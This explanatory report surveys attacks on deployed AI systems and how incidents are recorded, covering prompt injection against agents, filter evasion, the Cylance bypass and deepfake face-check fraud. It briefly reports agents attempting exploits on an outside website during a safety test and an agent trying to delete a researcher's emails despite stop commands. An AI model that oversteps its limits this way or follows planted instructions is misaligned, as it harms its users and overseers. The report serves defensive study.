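# Attacks on deployed AI systems: documented incidents and the threats expected by about 2029

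## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and how incidents become known

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes the system serve someone other than its owner or user, or that takes something from it. Examples include rewording a spam message until a filter lets it through, planting instructions in a web page for an AI assistant to pick up, and stealing a company's model. A deployed AI system is a machine-learning model in real use plus the software, data and permissions around it. Each of these parts can be attacked, and the model is rarely the only target. Computer scientists began studying such attacks in the early 2000s, when most of the models worth attacking were spam filters. Attacks can do more harm now because newer models read documents, handle customers' accounts and act on their users' behalf.

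### Classifiers, language models and agents

The older research is mostly about classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. They often return a score with the category. Spam filters and face-recognition gates are classifiers, as is the part of an antivirus program that assesses unfamiliar files. An attacker may want a wrong answer, which can be enough to put malware on a machine or let a stranger through a door. An attacker who sends queries and studies the answers, even correct ones, may also be able to copy the classifier or work out whether a particular person's record was among its training examples.

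Language models, which chatbots run on, learn from a large body of text and answer or act on written instructions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that the operator's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents and the output of other programs often reach the model in one stream of natural language. This is a particular weakness of language models. Conventional software mostly keeps commands apart from data, but a language model learns to separate them in training, and an attacker can try to make that separation fail.

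An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending email, running code or making payments, through tools it has been given. Tricking a plain chatbot produces only text, but an attacker who tricks an agent can get it to make a payment or delete a file with its own legitimate access, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

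### Five places to intervene

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats an AI system as an ordinary information system with models among its components. Its diagram has a training side, where the model learns, and an operating side, where it receives inputs, looks up internal or external knowledge and connects to other programs through plug-ins. Data from daily operation can flow back into training. An attacker can intervene at five points in this process.

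The most obvious way to attack an AI system is through its input. Changing a photograph, file or message so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category is called evasion. The equivalent for a language model is direct prompt injection, in which attackers use their own messages to it to get it to break its rules. When the target is a safety rule, this is usually called jailbreaking. The attacker often needs no more access than any customer has.

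In indirect prompt injection, a less visible kind of attack, the attacker may never interact with the model directly. Instead, they place instructions in content that the model may read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. When the victim makes an innocent request, the model fetches that content and reads the attacker's instructions along with it.

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in a model's training data, the sources it retrieves from, or its memory. Corrupted training data can distort a model for as long as the model is in use, and a false entry in an agent's memory can remain after the conversation that introduced it ends.

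Attackers can also target the software around the model, which has bugs like any other software. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component, such as a package or plug-in, and so reaches everyone who installs it. An attack on an AI system may therefore use entirely conventional methods.

Lastly, the model itself is worth stealing. Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. A rival without the weights can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A cruder method is to steal paying customers' passwords and access keys and use the model at the customers' expense.

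Published lists classify attacks differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues count eleven types by technical method, including rare ones such as Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a computer's memory chips. NIST, the American standards institute, sorts attacks first by kind of AI system and then by the attacker's aim. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that, as a result, model poisoning has three separate identifiers in NIST's list and two other entries describe the same attack from different angles. A longer list in a new edition is therefore not evidence that attackers have become more inventive.

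### Crimes committed with AI, and failures without an attacker

Allahbakhsh and colleagues give an example of a pure attack on an AI system. A company's security team uses an assistant that summarises alerts and recommends how urgent each one is. An outsider plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious alert, so no human looks at it. The servers are all intact, but the system has failed to do its job. The authors count a bad output as an attack only if a real adversary could feasibly have caused it, under stated assumptions about what that adversary can do, and only if the resulting behaviour defeats a purpose of the system. A chatbot that invents a court case unprompted has therefore made an error and has not been attacked.

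Crimes committed with AI also fall outside the definition. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-based tracker, listed the case of a British fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The victims were investors and the company, and ChatGPT worked as its user intended. The categories overlap when a criminal has to jailbreak a chatbot before it will help, because the jailbreak is both an attack on the chatbot and a step in the crime.

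Some failures can look like break-ins even though nobody attacked the AI system. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. According to a report by the research organisation Epoch AI in the AI Incident Database, agents in a safety evaluation run by the firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on Epoch's website in late October. Nobody had turned those agents against the people running them, so the remedy is tighter containment of tests. Better resistance to hostile input would not have prevented the attempts.

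Incident collections mix attacks on AI systems with criminal uses of AI and failures that involve no attacker. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, eleven of them grouped under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least three of the eleven concern attacks on AI systems: the takeover of well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot, a trading bot that a user reportedly induced to transfer $200,000 in tokens, and hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition. At least three others concern criminals using AI, including a ransomware operator that ran on a language model. At least three more involve no attacker, such as an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. Counting all eleven as attacks on AI systems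 would therefore overstate the number at least twofold.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for genuine attacks varies widely. A confirmed attack is one that a real adversary carried out and that demonstrably succeeded, such as the Instagram takeovers. An attempt seen in the wild is attack material that a real adversary placed, without public proof that it worked, such as a scam page with hidden instructions for an AI system that reviews advertisements. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carried out on a live product to show that it is possible. A laboratory result is an attack shown to work only on a test system or research model.

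MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, uses a comparable scale in ATLAS, its public knowledge base of attacks on AI. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" field that shows the level of evidence for each technique's use. The lowest level is "Feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" is above it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders use this field to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

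A total across all the grades is meaningless because each grade is evidence of something different. A laboratory result shows what is possible in principle. A demonstration shows that one product was open to the attack on one day, often before a repair. An attempt is evidence of intent, and only a confirmed attack is evidence of success and sometimes of the harm done. The counts also rise for unrelated reasons. Laboratory results increase with research budgets, and demonstrations increase with the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, so both can rise in a year when criminals do nothing new. A total may also count the same technique three times, as it moves from an academic paper to a product test and then into criminal use.

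### Where the record comes from

No authority keeps a complete register of attacks on AI systems, and the public record comes from a mix of sources. The most formal are breach notices. Laws in many countries require an organisation to tell people when their personal data has leaked, and the resulting letters tend to be specific about dates and data. But these laws apply only to personal data, so a company whose chatbot gave away money, or whose filter let malware through, may not have to notify anyone. A notice that mentions AI also does not necessarily describe an attack on an AI system. For example, the AI Incident Database includes a notice from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York about patient data that was reportedly entered into AI tools without authorisation during a research study.

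AI companies also publish threat reports on abuse they have found on their own services. They can see activity that outsiders cannot, but they choose what to release. Security firms watch customers' networks, public code and the open web, so they are good at finding attempts but much worse at learning whether those attempts worked. They also sell defences against these attacks. Surveys can reach victims who would never go public, but only if those victims noticed the attack.

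Incident collections draw on all this material, and their sizes vary widely. ATLAS, the most selective, held 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, a body that certifies security professionals, counted 57 as of about August 2026, along with 16 tactics and 170 techniques. Some of that growth comes from editorial effort. Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 20 new case studies to a joint project with sixteen companies, several of them banks, and the team now publishes monthly releases. Not all 57 case studies describe crimes, because some are exercises that companies ran against their own products.

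The AI Incident Database has a much broader scope, covering harms and near harms of every sort from AI in real use, and anyone may submit a report. Its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) recorded 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and the number rose to 148 for May to July. Atherton warns against reading clusters in the list as a measure of how often harms occur, since they partly reflect what the editors happened to be researching. Some of the newer entries concern events from years before.

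The OECD monitor is the largest collection, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. It defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-intelligence platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Entries from two days in November 2026 include job cuts at the airline Qantas, pupils cheating in exams with smart glasses and Norwegian limits on new data centres. The monitor is useful as a gauge of what the press reports about AI, but it can't be used to count attacks on AI until someone sorts the entries by hand. Its total is more than 300 times that of ATLAS, almost entirely because the two collections have different criteria for inclusion.

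### Two early attempts at measurement

Two academic studies tried to examine the subject more rigorously before agents were common. Both are now dated but still offer lessons about method.

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analysed 89 attack scenarios that they described as real-world. They took all 15 scenarios then in ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and the rest from academic papers. (The article gives the number of papers as both 13 and 14, but only 14 gives a total of 89.) The most frequent target, in 11 scenarios, was the convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. Attackers most often worked without inside knowledge of the model. Tidjon and Khomh also looked for flaws in the software that machine-learning engineers build on, starting from 854 public code repositories. The most common were ordinary software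 flaws, such as memory errors and bugs that let an outsider crash a program.

The figure of 89 is far too high because of how the sample was collected. A program gathered entries from 2018 to 2022 that matched the word "attack". Of the 60 left after duplicates were removed, only 13 involved a technique listed in ATLAS or its older counterpart for conventional hacking, and those 13 came down to eight separate records. The eight include a military drone in Libya, a $35 million bank fraud that used a cloned voice, and the $50 million theft from The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund whose flaw was in its contract code and unrelated to machine learning. Two of the eight describe the same research by the Chinese company Tencent on Tesla's driver assistance. Perhaps one, in which poachers got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos, shows a real adversary defeating an AI system.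 The academic papers mostly report laboratory results, and the ATLAS cases include an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's own Azure service. The study's findings about favourite targets therefore largely reflect what researchers liked to study.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) reports a survey on how many systems in industry were open to the attacks that academics study. Between April and July 2023, the researchers put 43 questions to 271 people who worked directly with machine-learning models, 201 of whom answered everything. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Slack groups and personal contacts, kept the survey anonymous and paid nobody.

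About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders query the model and see its outputs, while a quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access. Only 6.6% had training data that third parties could access. Evasion was feasible against 4.1% of the systems for an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and against 34.6% for an attacker working from the outside. Academic papers had assumed conditions far easier for attackers. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, a range that was rare in practice. However, almost half of the respondents (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further, which gives an attacker a way in that doesn't require access to the respondents' own data.

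Grosse and colleagues suggest that this small exposed surface may help explain why so few AI security incidents were known. That explanation was reasonable in 2023, but it does not apply to agents that read strangers' email. The survey also left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Its sample leaned towards Europe and North America and had a margin of error of around 6%. The questionnaire included a question about whether respondents had encountered an attack, but the paper gives no count of the answers.

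### How a disclosed flaw became an incident

An April 2026 entry in the OECD monitor shows how a security firm's discovery can add to a count of incidents. The entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, is based on a finding by the firm Capsule Security that an outsider could use public web forms to make AI agents on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce reveal confidential business data. Both companies issued patches.

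Microsoft's *CVE-2026-21520*, the official record of the Copilot Studio flaw, classes it as an information disclosure vulnerability. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment, which lists the exploit status as "Not Exploited", the maturity of any exploit code as "Unproven", and an official fix as available. On that evidence, the case is a demonstration, and under the OECD's distinction it is a hazard rather than an incident.

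The OECD monitor filed it as an incident. The justification, labelled "AI generated", describes the vulnerabilities as "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and treats the loss of data as harm that businesses had already suffered. The software probably misclassified the researchers' own test as a theft. Microsoft's status covers only its own product, and it means that the company knew of no exploitation, which doesn't prove that none took place. Still, the OECD entry names no attacker and no victim who lost data.

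One wrong label is not enough to estimate the error rate for the other entries, but the same mistake could happen with them. Security firms announce findings all year, headline writers like the word "attack", and software that works from news articles has no forensic report to check them against. Automated sorting is also spreading. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker in which language models classify the AI Incident Database's reports, and a pilot study that compared eight such models with expert reviewers. The comparison is a sensible precaution, but the tracker is not independent evidence of the incidents because it uses the same reports as the database.

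### Attacks that never enter the record

Other factors lower the count by an unknown amount. Many attacks leave little evidence. Someone who breaks into a computer network may leave a strange login or an altered file, but an attacker who steers a model through material it was supposed to read leaves the infrastructure unchanged. The damage may appear as a wrong recommendation, a misleading summary or a suppressed warning, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues observe. Models also make such mistakes without being attacked. Their outputs can vary from one run to the next, so an investigator who correctly suspects an attack may still fail to reproduce it.

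People who build these systems seem to have little idea whether they would notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents to rate the chance of detecting one on a scale up to 100, but had to discard the question because the answers were spread around the midpoint in an uninformative pattern.

A victim who notices an attack has reasons to keep quiet. Publicity can bring lawsuits, worry customers and encourage imitators, and confidentiality clauses or a police investigation may prevent disclosure. When the flaw is in a service that the provider hosts, the provider can fix it centrally, and customers may never learn it existed. Even candid reports have gaps. For example, Epoch AI's account of the agents on its website does not name the models or developers, because Epoch had not verified which were involved.

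Press coverage is the last filter. The OECD monitor relies on international news outlets, so an attack that only a local paper or a trade newsletter covered may never reach it. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage and found a series of earlier incidents that had drawn little or no attention abroad. Those were mostly fake videos and images that their makers had posted for people to see. A search of that kind would not find an attack on a company's internal assistant, because the public never sees it.

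## Getting past spam, malware and content filters

Spam filters, malware detectors and the systems that remove banned pictures from social networks all work in much the same way. A classifier scores how likely each item is to be harmful, and the filter blocks any item whose score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Any threshold will block some harmless items or let some harmful ones through.

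### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a spam filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and blocks everything at 0.9 or above. A crude scam might score 0.99 and a family photo 0.05. A well-written scam and a bank's genuine warning about a missed payment might both score 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 blocks the scam, but it also blocks the bank's warning. Only a better model can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

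Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the other direction in January 2025 by requiring more certainty before removing posts. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who called this a trade-off in which the company would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimate that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That implies hundreds of thousands of wrongly removed items a day, not counting its action against large spam attacks.

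At this scale, even very good filters miss a lot. A filter that stops 99.9% of 10 million harmful items lets 10,000 through. If it also blocks 0.1% of a billion innocent items, it wrongly blocks a million. Some attackers get more through than others, because someone who finds a version that passes can keep sending it until the operator notices.

### What counts as evasion

An attacker evades a filter with threshold t by changing an item x, whose score s(x) is at or above t, into a version x′ that still serves the attacker's purpose but has a score s(x′) below t. A scam email without its link or phone number may pass the filter, but it earns the scammer nothing. Evasion leaves the filter unchanged, whereas data poisoning with false spam reports changes it.

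Academic research has concentrated on a narrower idea, the adversarial example, which is an input changed so that a model no longer classifies it correctly, even though its true category is the same. Researchers usually want the change to be too small for a person to notice. To find it, they often compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust the input so that the model's score moves fastest in the desired direction. This requires a copy of the model, or many queries to estimate how it behaves. Criminals rarely need to make such subtle changes, because users do not look at the bytes of a malicious file before it runs, and customers for pornography will accept a blurred patch.

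### What scammers and spammers did

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords. They used the records of a commercial detector that examines screenshots of pages, and limited the search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and referred 9,174 that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The others had been hard to classify for unrelated reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from the detector's training data.

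The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name altogether on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that the phishers had used gradient calculations, but accept that they cannot rule this out from the finished pages. A larger weakness is that they searched only pages for which the detector gave an uncertain result, so they would have missed the most skilful evasions, which the detector would classify as harmless with high confidence. The pages were real attacks that partly succeeded, since the detector could not classify them clearly, but the study does not report how many people lost a password.

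Pornographic advertising provides a larger sample. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected just over 4 million images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban pornography. Their software found 4,353 images that combined sexual content with an advertiser's contact details and that at least one of four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, had missed. Advertisers had added visual noise to 48.9% of these images, covered parts of 34.8% and rotated 24.9%. More than a third (35.6%) got past all four detectors. These figures overstate how often such tricks work, because the sample excluded altered images that all four detectors caught.

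Yuan and colleagues also looked for the nearly invisible changes studied in academic research and found none. They tested their detection software on 200 such images they had made, and it flagged 196. The advertisers relied on repetition instead. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture, and one image on Tieba appeared 4,171 times from 251 accounts. These count as confirmed attacks because the adverts were live on platforms that prohibit them, though the study does not establish which filters each image had passed. The problem may be partly regional. A smaller search of about 80,000 images on Twitter found only six, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

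The copies of the Christchurch video show how hard it is to tell evasion from accident. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the live video. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) says that Facebook had too few examples of such footage for training, and that human reviewers could miss a real attack if the system also flagged thousands of video-game streams.

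Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) says that once the company had the original video, it made a digital fingerprint of it and automatically removed uploads that looked similar. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared, so roughly one in five of the copies it found had got past the first check. It identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. According to Rosen, a coordinated group kept re-editing the video to defeat detection, but many other people accidentally made it harder to match, for instance by filming a television screen. Although the group's uploads were a confirmed attack, Facebook did not publish how many of the 300,000 copies came from the group.

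### The Cylance bypass

In 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found a much more powerful way past a malware detector. It took apart Cylance's antivirus product, read its patents and discovered that its model was strongly biased towards files resembling a popular video game. The researchers then added harmless text from the game to malicious files. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* reports that this raised the score of a version of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999, on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). The product missed almost 90% of 384 altered malware samples.

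Cylance disputed that the flaw was a "universal bypass" and said it affected one component in certain circumstances. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), by the CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85% from the researchers and 50% from Cylance's own tests. The centre considered the effort required low at either rate. Cylance issued a fix within three days of the announcement. The centre expected the fix to stop this method but thought the model almost certainly had other features open to manipulation.

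This was a demonstration, and neither account reports that criminals used it. The work was divided differently than in the phishing and pornography cases. Finding the weakness took expert analysis, but anyone could then have exploited it without rewriting the malware. A technique that takes difficult research to discover can therefore become easy to use as soon as someone shares it.

### Whether filters need robust models

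In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations do not immediately need a robust model, one that outsiders cannot reliably force to give an answer they choose. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary items. Attackers have easier options than calculating gradients, and those who do calculate them with imperfect knowledge of the model succeed at most a third of the time in realistic tests. Raff and colleagues instead recommend safeguards around the model, such as requiring registration, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly and checking random samples by hand.

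Security firms have reasoned similarly. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when more common attacks already got past detectors. Battista Biggio, an academic who studies adversarial examples, answered that defending against them still raises attackers' costs, and that tests can expose blind spots even in complex systems.

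Raff and colleagues express the trade-off in a formula, where A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, p is the share of items that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by using a robust model instead. The formula assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of items are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

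Real losses can be much larger than that. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested a small image classifier that was right on 93.07% of unaltered pictures. Hardening it by training on altered pictures reduced that to 82.60%. By the formula, hardening would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 11% of items. Under a strong attack, however, the hardened version was right only 51.59% of the time, against 2.25% for the ordinary one. Allowing for those remaining failures raises the break-even share to about 17.5%. The share is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it often does in fraud.

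Attacks probably make up less than 1% of the inputs to most business software, but much of what a spam filter examines comes from people trying to get past it. On frequency alone, filters are among the best candidates for robust models. But robust training mainly protects against small changes, and the advertisers and phishers made large ones. Yuan and colleagues expected existing defences to do even worse on their images than on adversarial examples, because their images were much further from the originals. Hardened models might therefore have made these filters less accurate without stopping the tricks in use, which is a better reason for filter operators to hesitate than the supposed rarity of attacks.

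The evidence is mixed on the other half of the argument, that safeguards around the model will catch what it misses. Facebook's spam defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, check for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for abnormal behaviour, and examine the content itself last. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible. Hiding this information helps. In a 2021 laboratory contest where entrants could see detectors' scores, four teams got all ten of their phishing pages past all seven detectors, and one person working alone needed only 12 days. The email security company Proofpoint made the mistake of exposing scores in its live product, by attaching them to the emails it scanned. Researchers demonstrated an attack in which they used the scores to train a copy of the model and design messages that evaded the original.

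Some safeguards act only after people have seen the material. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the altered adverts. On Weibo, where the researchers had finished collecting data only five days earlier, 399 of 472 accounts were still active. Facebook added audio matching to find copies of the Christchurch video whose images had changed too much for visual matching, but hundreds of thousands of copies had already appeared. Late removal still hurts advertisers who depend on a large audience, but it is much less useful against malware, because a single missed file can be enough for an attack to succeed.

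Monitoring can also expose an attacker who tests many slightly different versions of an item. In laboratory trials by Eykholt and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge of the hardened classifier always succeeded without monitoring, but succeeded only 7% of the time when software checked for suspiciously similar queries. An attacker who could guess how far back the software checked evaded it almost every time. Monitoring doesn't help when attackers can study a product on their own computers, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance. Raff and colleagues treat Cylance as an exception for this reason and consider robust methods one of the few workable defenses. They also recommend these methods for governments, banks and suppliers whose models many other companies use.

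### Filters in 2025 and 2026

The phishing pages date from 2022, and the other criminal cases are older. More recent evidence from Meta's advertising business suggests that scammers may not need to disguise their adverts if the threshold for a ban is high enough. In a 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal documents, Horwitz and Tham found that Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. Fortune (2025) cites Meta's internal estimates, also reported by Reuters, that it showed as many as 15 billion "high-risk" adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

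Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. The 15 billion figure counts suspicious adverts, not proven frauds, and doesn't measure evasion. It shows how much suspect material a company can knowingly let through because it falls below the company's threshold. Scammers have also begun to try other ways of getting past advertising checks, including hidden text addressed to AI reviewers.

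Researchers failed to find computed changes in criminals' images, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a demonstration in which such changes got pictures past the nudity filters of live AI systems. Criminals have little reason to adopt these methods while a blurred logo or a rotated picture still gets through.

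## Deceiving face checks, vehicles and military sensors

Attackers can freely edit the messages and files that spam filters and malware detectors examine. Feeding false input to a model that uses a camera is harder, because the attacker has to put something in front of the lens or alter or replace the images before they reach the model. Fraudsters have done both, mostly against the face checks that banks and public agencies use to confirm identity online. There is less documented evidence of attacks on cars, and the evidence for the best-known military case consists of satellite pictures and a few remarks by officials.

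### How a remote face check works

A remote face check has three stages. First, the customer's phone captures a photograph or short video. A liveness test then checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by prompting the customer to blink or by searching the image for paper texture or screen glare. Finally, a comparison model scores how closely the face resembles a stored image, often the photo on an identity document. The customer passes if the score reaches a threshold.

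A face check has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it lets in, and the false rejection rate is the share of rightful owners it turns away. Moving the match threshold lowers one and raises the other. Suppose a bank's system accepts one impostor in 10,000 and rejects one owner in 100. If owners attempt a million logins a month, it rejects 10,000 of them, which gives the bank a commercial reason to relax the threshold.

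A false acceptance rate measured on random strangers can also be misleading, because criminals can choose whose face to present. At a rate of one in 10,000, a criminal with a million photographs could expect about 100 of them to pass as any given customer. Criminals in Brazil seem to be doing this. OECD's *Criminals Use AI Facial Comparison to Commit Identity Fraud in Brazil* (2026) reports that the credit bureau Serasa Experian found fraudsters using face-comparison tools to search for lookalikes. The entry is an AI-generated summary and does not give the number of "numerous fraud attempts" that worked, so it counts as an attempt seen in the wild.

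A good fake of the customer's face will pass the comparison, so only the liveness test can stop it. In a presentation attack, fraudsters show the camera a fake, such as a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's feed with a prepared video.

A face check that a bank advertises as certified can still accept a replaced camera feed. Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* describes tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that Vietnam requires online banking providers to meet. The tests measure whether a product can tell real people from printed and on-screen images. The standard covers only what someone presents to the camera, not video substituted for the camera's feed.

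### The tax-invoice, ID.me and GoldPickaxe cases

In an early large fraud, a group used injection against a government system. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market, animated the faces so that they seemed to nod and blink, and fed the videos to the identity check through a modified phone. Passing the check allowed the group's shell company to issue fake tax invoices to clients.

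The invoices had a total value of 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), but The Star (2021) reported on 31 March 2021 that the group's earnings were in the millions of yuan. The attack is confirmed, and both prosecutors and one of the suspects described it.

ID.me, a private company that verifies claimants for California's unemployment agency, faced a much cruder trick. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 fraudulent claims using stolen identities. InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* cites court documents alleging that he submitted forged driving licences and photographs of himself in a curly wig. In at least 78 claims he looked the same, whatever the age or sex of the person he impersonated.

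If the forged licences carried Jaklitsch's own picture, the face comparison was correct each time, because both images showed him. The system failed because it accepted the licences as genuine and did not detect sooner that one man was using dozens of names. A more accurate comparison model would not have helped with either problem.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* puts the losses at $3.4 million or more, out of over $7.5 million that the man sought. ID.me's investigators identified him and referred the case to federal law enforcement. He was sentenced in 2023 for this fraud and a separate one against a pandemic loan programme.

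The GoldPickaxe malware collects the material for such frauds from the victims themselves. *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, by the Singapore-based security firm Group-IB, describes versions for iPhones and Android phones. The iPhone version posed as Thai government apps, asked people to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and intercepted their text messages. Thailand announced a policy on face verification in March 2023 and enforced it from July. The earliest traces of GoldPickaxe date from October, so the criminals needed about three months to adapt.

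The evidence that thieves used these scans to get into bank accounts is second-hand. Group-IB had seen no documented case, but it reports that Thai police confirmed its suspicion that criminals were installing banking apps on their own phones and using the captured scans to pass the checks. The police statement doesn't include the number of victims. A person in Vietnam lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan for a malicious app. Group-IB thought GoldPickaxe had most likely reached the country, though it had no direct evidence.

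### Face-check fraud in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister answered a parliamentary question about criminals who copy people's faces and empty their bank accounts. The reported incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to the reply in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024). In 2025 a man in Amsterdam used faked faces to open accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names.

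ABN AMRO asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) says that a man submitted doctored images of his own face. He took some of the identity documents from social media and got others by advertising a flat and asking interested people for proof of identity. By the time of the verdict, the count had risen from 46 accounts to 47. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam court sentenced him on 17 June 2026 to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended.

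He also has to pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That sum probably understates the harm, because criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, and the victims of such schemes lose their own money. This is the best established of the recent cases, since a court has convicted the man and the method is public.

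Brazil has had larger operations, but less detail is available about them. On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police moved against a group that had broken into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the government's login for public services. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025) lists deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks among the group's methods. A blog post by Brownpipe mentions five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. In April 2026 police broke up another group that had used faked faces to pass telephone companies' checks and take over victims' phone lines, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026). Control of a phone line is valuable because many banks send login codes to it.

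Banks in Vietnam must scan the customer's face for any transfer of 10 million dong (about $380) or more. In 2025, police arrested 14 people on suspicion of laundering 1 trillion dong ($38.4 million) from a gambling website, Biometric Update reports. The alleged leader paid local people to open accounts and submit 30-second videos of themselves, which he used to make AI versions of them that could approve transfers without them. Comparing the face with the one on file does little to stop this, because both belong to the registered account holder. Biometric Update also reports that fraudulent accounts fell by 72% after Vietnam introduced biometric verification, so the checks may still stop many gangs even though some can beat them.

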